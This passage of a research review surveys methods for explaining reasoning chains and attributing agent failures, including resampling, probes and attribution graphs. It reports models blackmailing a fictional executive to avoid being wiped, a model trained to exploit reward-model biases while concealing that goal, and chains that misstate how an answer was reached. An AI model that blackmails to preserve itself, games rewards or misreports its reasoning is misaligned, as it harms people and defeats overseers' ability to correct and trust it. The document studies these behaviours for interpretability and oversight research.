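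Liu and colleagues compare the chain's stated logic with the model's actual dependence on its steps. They also separate steps that lead logically to the answer from off-path steps that don't, and found that the share of dependence going to off-path steps had a weak or inconsistent connection with correctness. One reason may be that an off-path step can lead the model to check its work, as in the hexadecimal chain, where the 20-bit calculation wasn't part of the derivation of 19 but conflicted with it.

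### Do calculations really matter less?

Plans may rank above calculations partly because of the similarity filter. Embeddings capture what a sentence is about better than they capture exact figures. "So that makes 20 bits" and "So that makes 19 bits" could easily have a similarity above 0.8, and the filter would then discard the replacement as having the same meaning, although the answer has changed. This would lower the scores of calculations more than those of plans. Bogdan and colleagues report that replacements for calculations differed from the original less often than replacements for plans, but they measured difference with the same embedding similarity.

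The threshold also has no independent justification. Because it is the median, about half of all replacements count as different regardless of the data. A stricter threshold ensures that the remaining replacements differ in meaning from the original, but leaves fewer of them. Bogdan and colleagues warn that scores become unreliable when fewer than about ten remain. If the true success rate is 40%, the standard error is 15 percentage points with ten replacements and 5 points with a hundred.

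Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, avoid the filter. They measure a step's importance by its advantage, as in reinforcement learning. This is the chance that the model reaches a particular answer once the step is included, minus the chance just before it. That answer is usually the one the model gave in the original run, whether or not it was correct. Unlike KL divergence, the advantage shows whether the step made the answer more or less likely.

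They estimated each chance from 50 continuations. A chain with hundreds of steps will produce some large changes by luck, so they used an algorithm that looks for places where the chance jumps and then stays at its new level. They call a step consequential if there is at least a 95% probability that it changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points.

Consequential steps were fairly rare and hard to recognise. In one geometry problem, the model twice generated a step about a possible error in its earlier work. The first was about how it had set up the problem, and nothing changed. The second was about the coordinates of point A. The model found a wrong sign there, and the probability of the answer it eventually gave rose from about 52% to 94%. Capable LLM judges that read the chains picked out consequential steps better than a simple baseline did, but fell well short of the best result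 possible given the noise in the data.

Du and colleagues' results only partly support *Thought Anchors*. With Qwen3-1.7B in its thinking mode, in which it writes a long chain before answering, expressions of uncertainty were among the steps most often consequential in correct responses, but so were calculations, which rank low in *Thought Anchors*. The two studies are not directly comparable, because Du and colleagues used a much smaller model, split chains at blank lines instead of sentence ends, included easy problems, and counted steps above a cut-off instead of averaging a score. Still, given the conflicting results for calculations, it is too early to treat planning as generally more important than calculation.

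Du and colleagues also report that the chance of a correct answer stayed above one half from the first step to the last in 61% of responses with thinking mode on, compared with 24% with it off. They conclude that thinking mode mostly helps by giving the model a strong idea of the answer before it starts to reason. The measure doesn't show that, because each continuation includes all the remaining reasoning. A high chance at the start means that the model reliably solves the problem, not that it already knows the answer. For example, a model that multiplies large numbers correctly 95% of the time by writing out the partial products would have a high chance from the start, even though it needs every product to reach the answer.

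### Many chains instead of one

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that a single chain is a poor basis for explaining a reasoning model. The model samples each chain from a distribution of possible chains, and a claim that one sentence caused a decision is a claim about what would have happened without it. Researchers can't list the whole distribution, but they can sample continuations from chosen points and compare them.

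The main experiments use a fictional scenario by Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic. An AI assistant called Alex reads in company emails that an executive, Kyle Johnson, will wipe it at 5 p.m. and that he is having an affair. Some models respond by threatening to expose him, and their reasoning chains often contain statements such as "My primary goal is survival." These statements alone do not show that a wish to survive caused the blackmail.

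Macar and colleagues collected 20 chains that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models, three of them with more than 200 billion weights, and resampled every sentence 100 times. They found that ordinary counterfactual importance was fairly similar for all types of sentence. One likely reason is that a model can drop an idea in one place and write it again a few sentences later. They therefore measured how persistently each idea returned:

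1. Remove the sentence and let the model continue.
2. Search the new text for the sentence closest in meaning to the original.
3. If the similarity is above a threshold, the idea has returned. Go to that sentence and resample from there.
4. Repeat until the idea no longer returns or the number of rounds reaches a limit.

An idea's resilience is the number of rounds it survives. Statements about self-preservation had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Macar and colleagues then calculated a score called counterfactual++ importance, using only the continuations in which the idea never came back. Self-preservation statements scored lower than plans, at between about 0.001 and 0.003 nats. For a decision between two options that started at even odds, this corresponds to a shift of roughly 2 to 4 percentage points.

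The low score for self-preservation is informative, because the models still chose blackmail about as often when they never mentioned survival. Macar and colleagues note that this doesn't settle whether self-preservation plays a role inside the network, since they only examined text. The high score for plans is less informative, because it partly follows from how the researchers chose the continuations. A typical plan sentence says that Alex should send Kyle a threatening email. The new score is based only on continuations in which no such sentence ever appears, and a model that never writes about a threat is unlikely to make one.

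### Handwritten and resampled changes

The chain-editing tests in the previous section can produce text that the model would almost never write. In *Thought Branches*, Macar and colleagues also compared two ways to insert a thought, such as a doubt or an ethical concern, into chains leading toward blackmail. In an off-policy edit, the researchers insert a handwritten sentence or one from another chain. In an on-policy edit, they sample many continuations from the model at that point and pick one that expresses the intended thought.

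Most off-policy edits had almost no effect. On-policy edits had much larger effects, and inserting some thoughts this way eliminated blackmail. The model also ignored 25% of handwritten sentences but only 11% of resampled ones. An editing test with handwritten text could therefore make a chain seem to hardly matter when the model was only ignoring an unnatural sentence.

On mathematics problems, however, the model ignored 32% of resampled sentences but 9% of handwritten ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context than a change of strategy does.

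Editing can also make a step look more important than it is. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) tested Qwen3-4B on questions that require linking several facts. Changing a step in the text switched the answer to the predicted alternative in 88% of cases. Patching only the activations at that step's position did so in about 77%. The gap was 20 percentage points for questions with two links and 7 for those with six. The paper attributes the gap to text edits exaggerating how much the model depends on its steps. Patching may instead underestimate that dependence, because a patch in one layer doesn't change information the network has already taken from the step in earlier layers.

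The smaller Qwen3-1.7B depended less on its stated steps, and the paper reports that only this weaker model relied on them less as problems got harder. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also argues that the role of the written steps depends on problem difficulty. It altered chains from Google's Gemma-2-9B, an ordinary language model, and classified more than 21,000 continuations, but included only questions the model had originally answered correctly.

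### Causes and signals

A sentence can predict an outcome almost perfectly while having almost no effect on it. Macar and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to decide whether to interview applicants for an IT job. When a chain contained "Therefore, the answer is no", the model rejected the applicant 99% of the time. But resampling showed that this sentence had almost no effect, because the earlier reasoning had already determined the decision. Ranking sentences only by their correlation with rejection would put it near the top.

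To find sentences with a real effect, they generated 500 chains for each version of a résumé, resampled once from every sentence, and grouped similar sentences together. For one applicant, "He's bilingual in English and Spanish" lowered the chance of an interview by 5.9 percentage points. For another, "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised it by 7.5 points, perhaps because it separated the decision to interview from the later decision to hire.

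These effects depend on what the chain already contains, so they are easy to misread. Macar and colleagues write that calling an applicant overqualified was among the strongest influences towards rejection. Yet their tables list "So maybe he's overqualified" among the sentences that most favoured an interview for four of the eight résumés, with effects of about one point. This may be because the model had already noted the applicant's seniority, so the chance of an interview had dropped before it wrote this sentence.

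An influence can also be spread over so many sentences that no single one reveals it. Macar and colleagues took 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint about a professor's opinion made a model choose a wrong option more often. For each question, they selected a chain that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the question without the hint, along with the opening sentences of the chain, and let it finish. The more sentences they included, the more often the model chose the hinted option, and the increase was usually gradual.

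They call this nudged reasoning, meaning that the hint biases many small choices along the way. This supports Zaman and Srivastava's argument that a chain can omit a hint and still contain the reasoning that produced the answer. But any chain that argues for an option will probably make a model more likely to choose it, whether or not a hint inspired the argument. Comparing the hinted chains with unhinted ones that reached the same wrong answer would show how much of the effect is due to the hint. The model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had the hint, which is more direct evidence of the hint's influence and suggests that it made the model less likely to reconsider.

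Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the point at which an answer is settled. They forced three newer models, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B, to answer after each sentence of their reasoning on mathematics, logic and science questions, and tracked their confidence. They call the sentence with the largest increase in confidence the commitment boundary. In gpt-oss-20b's chains for one set of mathematics problems, that increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary came after 13–23% of the chain for gemma and 43–68% for gpt-oss.

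After the boundary, the chains often still included doubts and rechecks of earlier work, but the models' forced answers barely changed. Scalena and colleagues call these later steps epiphenomenal, meaning that they accompany the answer without affecting it. They also tested this by altering a fifth of the numbers on one side of the boundary in gpt-oss's chains. The answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when the altered numbers came before the boundary and in 95% when they came after it.

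The pattern is clear, but "epiphenomenal" is too strong. When the researchers altered half the numbers after the boundary, 28% of answers changed, so some answers still depended on that text. They also excluded chains that raised the model's confidence only a little, which makes a large jump more likely in the rest. A forced answer shows what the model would answer at that point, but not whether further reasoning could change that answer. In the hexadecimal chain, the model reached 19 in sentence 41 but returned to 20 several times, and its continuations did not all end in 19 until after sentence 73. Rechecking can be worthwhile even if it usually confirms the answer, because it may occasionally catch an error.

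### What the methods cost

Resampling takes a great deal of computation. These are the approximate requirements for one chain of 144 sentences, the average in *Thought Anchors*:

| Method | Work for one chain | Access |
|---|---|---|
| forced answers | 14,400 short answers | replay |
| resampling, with or without the filter | 14,400 continuations to the end | replay |
| attention suppression | 144 passes over the chain | activations |
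| receiver heads | one pass over the chain | activations |

Resampling all 20 chains takes about 288,000 continuations. If the average continuation is half as long as a full chain, explaining the answers to 10 problems requires generating some 600 million tokens. Measuring resilience takes even more computation, because each idea may need several rounds of resampling. Macar and colleagues consider resampling suitable for analysis after the fact but not yet for monitoring a model while it runs. Du and colleagues used half as many continuations per step and still had to leave out chains of more than 600 steps, which made up about a fifth of the thinking model's chains.

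Researchers can reduce the compute needed. The résumé study needed only one continuation per sentence because it pooled similar sentences from many chains, but this gives the average effect of a type of sentence, not the effect of one sentence in one chain. Using receiver heads takes almost no extra compute, so a researcher could use them to choose which sentences to resample, but with a correlation of 0.22 this would miss many important sentences.

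Researchers also resample agents' actions, where each continuation may use real tools. *AGORA* (2026) limits how much has to be run by sampling only the agent's next action, four times with a past step in its context and four times without it. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) runs the agent to the end, and warns that resampling one step also resamples every random choice after it, so a change in the outcome may come from a later step.

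## What do internal activations add to the text?

Resampling shows what happens when a model writes a different sentence, but it reveals little about what the network computed while writing the original one. Researchers who have a model's weights can record its activations at every token without generating new text. The activations sometimes reveal an answer the model hasn't written yet, or a method different from the one it describes. They can also contain information that has no effect on the output.

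### Activations and probes

Each layer ℓ produces a list of activations, h(ℓ, t), for each token t. The last layer's list determines the probability of each possible next token. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, has 36 layers that each produce 2,560 activations per token, so a 5,000-token chain of thought yields about 460 million activations.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from these numbers. The simplest kind is linear:

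p = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ converts the sum into a probability. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the model in the invented airline run represented the type of ticket when it wrote down the fee:

1. She collects many similar runs, half of them with the cheapest type of ticket and half with a dearer one.
2. She records the activations at the point where the agent notes the fee, and labels each recording with the ticket type.
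3. She fits w and b on some of the runs.
4. She tests the probe on the others.

If the probe does well on the unseen runs, a weighted sum of the activations can extract the ticket type. But the ticket type is also in the text, so we would expect the activations to hold some trace of it. A useful control is to train the same probe on a network with random weights, because that probe's accuracy doesn't depend on anything the model learned.

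### Attribution graphs

A probe answers a question that the researcher chose in advance. An attribution graph starts from one output token and traces the computation back to the parts of the network that contributed most. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) set out the method, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. It works roughly as follows:

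1. Single neurons usually respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore train a transcoder, a second network that approximates what the neurons do using "features", only a few of which are active at once. The one for Haiku had 30 million.
2. They label features by looking at the texts that activate them. One might respond to mentions of Texas, for example.
3. For one prompt, they calculate how strongly each active feature contributes to other features and to the output. "Error nodes" stand for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce.
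4. They remove the weak connections and group similar features by hand.
5. They change some features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contained a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This shows that the model had used the intermediate step, Texas, without writing it down.

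### From one token to thousands

An attribution graph explains one token, so a chain of 5,000 tokens would need 5,000 graphs and some way to combine them. Each graph also takes the earlier text as given. It might trace the €70 in step 5 of the airline run back to the €20 note, but explaining the note would require another graph, just as feature attribution had to start again at each step. The method copies attention patterns from the original model without explaining them, so a graph can show what information arrived from an earlier token but not why the model attended to that token.

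The difficulty with probes is choosing which tokens to use. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained linear probes on the activations at single tokens to predict a reasoning model's final answer, and the probes performed near chance. They had more success with an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token so far and predicts from the weighted activations. Because they trained it on chains cut off at random points, it worked at any stage of the reasoning. Other researchers average the activations over a sentence or a fifth of the chain, which keeps the data manageable but makes it harder to see what happens at a single token.

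### Reading the answer early

Boppana and colleagues used their probes to find out when a model's answer becomes predictable. They studied two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion weights) and GPT-OSS (120 billion), on a corrected version of MMLU and on GPQA-Diamond, a harder set of science questions. At successive points in each chain of thought, they predicted the final answer in three ways: with an attention probe, by forcing the model to answer immediately, and by having Gemini-2.5-Flash read the text so far.

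On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, while the text reader caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues compared how steeply the probe's and the text reader's accuracy rose over the chain. For R1, the average difference in slope was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so about half of the gap remained on the harder GPQA-Diamond questions.

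A chain of thought is called performative when the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. In one example, a probe of the model's activations assigned over 90% probability to the eventual answer before the reasoning began. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term in question and went through all four options three times.

Early predictability is weaker evidence than the word "performative" suggests. On an easy question a first guess is usually right, so a probe that detects the first guess will usually predict the final answer. In another of the paper's examples, about a line of Python code, the probe's confidence in one option rose to 90%. At step 38 the model took into account that the question specified Python 3, and both the text and the probe switched to a different answer. If the model had been stopped at 90%, the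 rest of the reasoning would have seemed performative, even though it changed the answer. The text reader could also reply "N/A" when the chain hadn't yet indicated an answer, while the probe always had to guess, which may account for part of the gap between them.

The study also examined steps where the model backtracks, reconsiders or has a sudden realisation. According to the abstract, these occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe's prediction shifts a lot. The pattern is weaker in the figures for R1 on MMLU, where such steps made up 2.0% of all steps in chains where the probe stayed above 90% confidence throughout, and 4.5% in the other chains. This difference is some evidence that the steps express real uncertainty, but they didn't reliably come just before or just after a shift in the probe's prediction.

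The probe's confidence matched its accuracy well, so the researchers could use it to stop the model early. On MMLU, stopping R1 at 95% confidence and taking the probe's answer saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence saved half the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy. So the later text made no difference to the result for most of the easy questions, although it may still have mattered for questions like the Python one.

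### Steps that can't be removed

Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, probed for something else: whether the model could have done without a particular step. They took correct solutions to mathematics problems from five reasoning models with 1.5 to 20 billion weights, and searched each one for a small set of steps that met two conditions:

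- **Sufficiency:** when the model sees only these steps and must answer at once, it is right in at least four of five attempts.
- **Attainability:** the shortened text is still something the model might plausibly write. On a scale where the full chain scores 1 and jumping straight to the correct answer scores 0, it must score at least 0.8.

The second condition rules out a trivial solution, in which the only remaining step states the answer.

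To decide which steps to try removing first, they used gradients, which measure how sensitive the probability of later steps is to small changes in an earlier one. The remaining steps made up 18–31% of the text up to the point where the model could first answer. When Gemini-2.5-Pro ranked the steps from the text instead, 31–43% remained. Removing steps in random order left 22–33%, only a few percentage points more than using gradients. Random order left less text than Gemini's ranking in every comparison, and less than the gradients in one of ten.

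The probes distinguished necessary steps from removable ones with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They used only activations from the step itself and the text before it. Gemini reached at most 60% from reading the text. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the model represents a step's importance before writing the steps that depend on it, and that the text alone probably isn't enough to detect this.

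Their own cross-model test casts doubt on the second conclusion. They fed one model's chains into another and trained probes on the second model's activations. These probes predicted the first model's labels about as well as probes on the first model's own activations did. The second model saw only the text, so the text must contain the information. The probe was trained on thousands of labelled steps to extract it, while Gemini had only instructions. A text classifier trained on the labels also did worse than the probe, but it was a much smaller network.

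The labels also give the probe an advantage, because they come from gradients inside the model and the probe's training and test data left out the steps that were hardest to classify. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge the risk of circularity and ran a control with other labels.

### The stated method and the one used

Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph to study how Haiku added 36 and 59, and found two main paths. One estimated the size of the sum and led to a feature for results near 92. The other used a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and led to a result ending in 5. Together they gave 95. Neither path matches the carrying method the model described afterwards.

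The 6-and-9 feature is also active in text that contains no written sum. One example is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year, 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998, which ends in 8 as 9 + 9 does. This confirms that the model uses the feature to do the arithmetic.

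In another experiment, the misleading account was part of the chain of thought itself. Haiku had to find cos(23423) and multiply it by 5, but it can't calculate this cosine directly. In one version, the user claimed to have worked out the final result by hand and gotten 4. The graph showed that Haiku combined the 4 from the hint with the 5 it was about to multiply by to get a cosine of 0.8. It then wrote the calculation in the usual order, as if it had found the 0.8 first.

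Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for the division moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers suggested other results, the chain of thought consistently ended at the suggested figure. In a comparison problem involving the square root of 0.64, the graph showed the model taking the square root of 64, and the model arrived at 8 whatever the user suggested.

A hint test on the text alone would also have shown that the answer followed the user's suggestion. The graph also shows that the model did this by dividing the suggested result by 5. It doesn't explain why the model used the hint, because that depends on attention.

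Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that these examples are selective. Their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of the computation. They also had a good idea of what they would find in the trigonometry problem, whereas an auditor looking for an unknown fault in a long chain of reasoning would not.

### Checking a chain from its computation

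Reading graphs by hand is slow. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, trained a classifier to tell from a graph whether a reasoning step is correct. They replaced parts of Llama 3.1 8B with transcoders, built an attribution graph for each step the model wrote, and summarized each graph with statistics such as the number of active features and the density of connections. They trained the classifier on these statistics, without any information about what the features meant.

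AUROC is the probability that the method gives a randomly chosen wrong step a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is chance. The last column shows the share of correct steps the method flags as wrong when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of errors.

| Task | AUROC, graphs | AUROC, best other method | Correct steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| true-or-false logic | 0.76 | 0.59 | 79% |
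| arithmetic | 0.92 | 0.76 | 37% |
| school word problems (GSM8K) | 0.70 | 0.63 | 80% |

The other methods included probes on the model's activations, which scored between 0.53 and 0.56, so the structure of the computation contains information about errors that those probes missed. But the method raises too many false alarms for practical use. Only 0.2% of the steps in the logic task were wrong, so in 100,000 steps the method would catch 190 of the 200 errors and flag about 79,000 correct steps. A short program can already check arithmetic, and Zhao and colleagues describe their method as a scientific instrument that needs too much computation to serve as an everyday checker.

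The graphs may be more useful for finding out why a step went wrong. Zhao and colleagues report that error patterns differ between kinds of task, and that they corrected some faulty reasoning by changing single features. They used an ordinary model rather than a reasoning model because they expected search and backtracking to obscure the basic computation.

A correct step can still misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, tried to detect unfaithful chains with a tool called the Jacobian lens. It estimates how a small change at layer ℓ would affect the last layer, L, at the same position and later ones:

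J(ℓ) = average over t of Σ over t′ ≥ t of ∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Multiplying an activation by J(ℓ) and applying the model's usual output step gives a probability for every word in the vocabulary. The most probable words are those the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later, though the model may never write them.

The lens comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026). As Wang and colleagues describe that paper's account, early layers give no stable words, middle layers form a "workspace", and later layers act as "motor" layers. If the model can put only some of its internal content into words, even an honest self-report could include only that content. The rough estimates in Haiku's addition may be something the model can't put into words. Other content may be something the model could put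 into words but that still doesn't appear in its chain of thought.

VERITAS, the detector that Wang and colleagues built on the lens, compares faithful and unfaithful chains for the same question. It finds the words that separate them at each layer and in each fifth of the chain. For example, it associated "text", "provided" and "assess" with faithful chains. A linear classifier then scores new chains by how closely their activations match the words VERITAS found. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on faithful and on unfaithful chains, was 0.75 with one model's activations and 0.74 with another's. The best competing methods scored 0.66 and 0.64, and LLM judges were close to chance at 0.58 and 0.50.

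These activations mostly come from a different model than the one that wrote the chain. Wang and colleagues fed chains from many models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, into Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B and recorded those two models' activations. On one of the two benchmarks, a chain counted as faithful if it acknowledged a hint, which anyone can check by reading it. On the other, human experts assigned the labels. VERITAS may be good at detecting chains labeled unfaithful in these ways, but it can't show that a chain's text differs from the computation of the model that wrote it. The judges it outperformed were also small, with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

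### Present but unused

To test whether a model uses the information that a probe finds, researchers can alter the activations and see whether the output follows. In steering, they add a multiple of the probe's direction to each activation:

h′ = h + m · α · w

The list w is the probe's direction scaled to length one, α is the typical size of an activation in that layer, and m sets the strength.

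Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, studied models that tend to invent solutions to unsolvable mathematics problems. Using seven models with up to 31 billion weights, they trained one probe to predict whether a problem was solvable and another to predict whether the model would treat it as solvable. When a prompt warned that the problem might have no solution, the second probe's prediction usually changed far more often than the first's. The difference was largest for Gemma 4, where only the second probe's prediction changed for 55% of the problems and only the first's for 8%. They also report that steering made the models better at declining unsolvable problems.

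They conclude that a model can recognise an unsolvable problem without saying so, and that the two directions are distinct. But the directions overlap considerably. Their cosine similarity ranged from 0.26 to 0.65, while unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a similarity near zero. The second probe also had an easier task, because it saw activations from throughout the response, including places where the model may already have written its verdict.

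Steering doesn't always work. Xiros and colleagues cite a study by Sanyal and colleagues that also found a direction for solvability, but moving the activations along it didn't change the final answers. A probe could read the information, but the model didn't seem to use it. Sometimes the model computes the information too late to use it. *Opening the Black Box* describes work by Biran and colleagues on questions that require two facts. Models often failed these questions because they identified the first fact only in a late layer. Copying that activation back into an earlier layer and rerunning the rest of the network corrected some of the answers.

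A successful intervention shows that the model responds to a change in its activations, but a large change can create a state that never occurs in normal use, just as a handwritten sentence can create an unnatural chain of thought. The evidence is better when the change is specific, as when the year moved from 1995 to 1998.

Lindsey and colleagues also intervened on a model with a hidden goal. Other researchers had trained it to exploit known biases in reward models, the programs that score a language model's responses during training, and had penalised it for mentioning those biases. A feature related to the biases was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one of 100 when they removed the conversation format. One bias favoured poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Suppressing the related features reduced the probability of such a verse from about 48%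 to 12%. The model's own account would have been unreliable here, because it had been trained to conceal the goal.

### Agents that act over many steps

These experiments used multiple-choice questions, mathematics and short prompts, and most of the models were small and open. None of the experiments followed an agent through a series of tool calls. The next section covers probes that researchers have trained to locate the failed step in an agent's run.

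In principle, a probe works on an agent's context as it does on any other text, because the context contains everything the agent has read and written. If the probe for ticket type detected the cheapest type when the airline agent noted the €20 fee, the researcher could strengthen the activation direction for that type and have the model write the note again. A corrected fee would suggest that the model had given the ticket type too little weight. If the probe detected the wrong type or none, the error probably began when the model read the reservation.

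The amount of data is a practical obstacle. At two bytes per number, the activations of a model the size of Qwen3-4B take up about 18 gigabytes for a run of 100,000 tokens. A developer with the weights doesn't need to store the activations, since she can recompute them later by running the text through the model again. This only works if the log contains exactly what the model received, including its instructions and every tool result. In a multi-agent system, she would need such a log for each agent, because agents normally exchange text and not activations.

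Developers who can't see the activations of a model they rent can pass the agent's log through an open model and study that model's activations, as Wang and colleagues did with chains of thought. They would then learn how the open model processes the log, which may differ from how the original agent processed the same text.

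## Which step, and which agent, made a run fail?

Failure attribution is the task of identifying the step, and the agent, responsible for a failed run. Developers need this information to fix an agent, but it can be hard to find because a log of a hundred steps may contain several mistakes, only some of which contributed to the failure. Researchers have tried having language models read the log, training probes on activations, and rerunning the agent with one step changed. They also define responsibility differently, so two methods can identify different steps in the same run and both be correct under their own definitions.

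### The decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave a formal definition that later studies often use. Let Z(τ) be 1 if the trajectory τ failed and 0 if it succeeded. Suppose agent i made a mistake at step t. Replace that action with a correct one, keep the earlier steps, and let the later steps follow from the correction. If τ(i, t) is the new trajectory, the mistake is a decisive error when

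Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i, t)) = 0

A run can contain several decisive errors. The earliest one counts as the responsible step, and the agent that took that step is the responsible agent.

In the invented airline run, the earliest decisive error is the misread fee at step 3, because the agent would have left the ticket alone if it had read the fee correctly. Correcting the quote at step 6 or not making the booking call at step 7 would also have prevented the failure, but those steps come later. Step 8 isn't decisive, because telling the customer the true price would not have undone the booking.

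Someone has to decide which actions were mistakes before the formula can choose among them. In the definition, later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness", so the continuation isn't necessarily what the agent would have done by itself. With that much help, changing almost any step before the booking could lead to a successful run. For example, a better plan at step 1 could have told the agent to check the fee against the ticket type. Step 1 is ruled out only because nobody would call the original plan a mistake.

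### Labelling failures by hand

Zhang and colleagues also built Who&When, a dataset of 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm assembled 126 of these systems, choosing agents and tools to suit each question, and their logs have at most ten steps. The other system is Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents whose logs have 5 to 130 steps.

Three experts divided the logs among themselves. For each log, one expert named the agent and step responsible for the failure, gave a reason, and noted whether they were certain. The experts were unsure of between 15% and 30% of their labels. They discussed those cases until they agreed, then checked one another's work. In total they spent 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per log.

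Since only one person labelled each log at first, Who&When can't show how often independent experts would choose the same step. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured agreement on a later dataset in *Repair or Resample?*, asking three people to find the earliest point in each of 536 failed runs where someone could have acted. All three chose the same point in 74% of runs, and at least two did in 96%, so any two people agreed about 81% of the time on average. On a dataset like this, a method that scored far above 81% would have learned one group's labelling habits.

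### Asking a language model to find the step

Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of using an LLM judge. In the all-at-once method, the judge reads the whole log and names the agent and the step in one answer. In the step-by-step method, it reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it judges to contain a mistake. In a binary search, it picks which half of the log contains the mistake, then receives only that half, and repeats this until one step is left, so a log of 64 steps takes six rounds.

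These are the results with GPT-4o as the judge, averaged over tests in which it did and didn't know the correct answer to the original question:

| Method | Agent, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, short logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random guess | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| all at once | 52.7% | 54.3% | 13.0% | 4.4% |
| step by step | 30.6% | 33.6% | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| binary search | 37.1% | 44.0% | 20.3% | 6.9% |

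The "short" logs come from the algorithm-generated systems, and the "long" ones come from Magentic-One. On average, all-at-once judging found the right agent 53.5% of the time, and step-by-step judging found the right step 14.2% of the time. The paper's abstract reports both figures as the results of "the best method", although they come from different methods. On short logs, all-at-once judging found the right step less often than guessing would have.

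Zhang and colleagues suggest that a judge needs the whole conversation to see which agent caused the failure, but loses track of individual steps when the text is long. Step-by-step judging has the opposite weakness, because the judge has to recognise a mistake before seeing its consequences. In the airline run, it would have to notice the misread fee at step 3 without knowing about the €170 charge. All three methods scored close to zero on logs of 93 steps or more.

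Those figures are now history. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic on part of Who&When:

| Model | Agent, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, short logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 67.9% | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 57.1% | 50.8% | 25.0% |
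| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 82.1% | 50.8% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 78.6% | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 67.9% | 42.9% | 28.6% |

The best step accuracy is about twice GPT-4o's on short logs and more than four times as high on long ones. Zheng and colleagues report that much smaller open models found the right step in the long logs at most 11% of the time, yet they write that the larger models "only modestly outperform" the small ones on those logs.

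The number of test logs isn't reported, but every percentage is consistent with 63 short logs and 28 long ones. The best results would be 33 of the 63 short logs and 11 of the 28 long ones, with 95% confidence intervals of roughly 40–64% and 24–58%. Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 5 on long logs would be a single log. The table is good evidence of progress since 2025, but not of how the newer models rank.

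### What the judge doesn't get to see

Some of the errors may come from the logs, because Who&When records what each agent wrote but not the instructions and context it received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that at least 21% of the failures in Who&When can't be reliably attributed without that information. Their dataset, TraceElephant, contains 220 failures with the agents' inputs, instructions and settings. The failures come from Magentic-One, from systems assembled by the same algorithm as in Who&When, and from SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs software.

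Giving an all-at-once judge the full record, rather than only the outputs, raised its accuracy on these failures from 16% to 28% for the step and from 51% to 62% for the agent. The inputs therefore help a great deal, but even with them the judge got the step wrong in most failures.

The most accurate method that only read the record was an agent that looked up parts of it as needed. It identified the responsible step in 30% of failures. Letting it rerun the system to test its guesses raised this to 33%, about six more failures out of 220. Judges were especially bad at finding early mistakes in Magentic-One. They found 8% of the responsible steps that occurred in the first third of a run and 52% of those in the last third. A poor division of the task, for example, can look sensible until several agents have acted on it.

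### Probes for the failing step

Zheng and colleagues then asked whether small models have information about the failing step that they don't express when prompted. They tested seven open models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, using linear probes of the kind described in the previous section:

1. Run a failed log through the model once, without generating any text.
2. Record the activations at the last token of every step, at two points in each layer.
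3. Label the activations from the annotated failing step 1 and those from all other steps 0.
4. Train a separate probe for each recording point.
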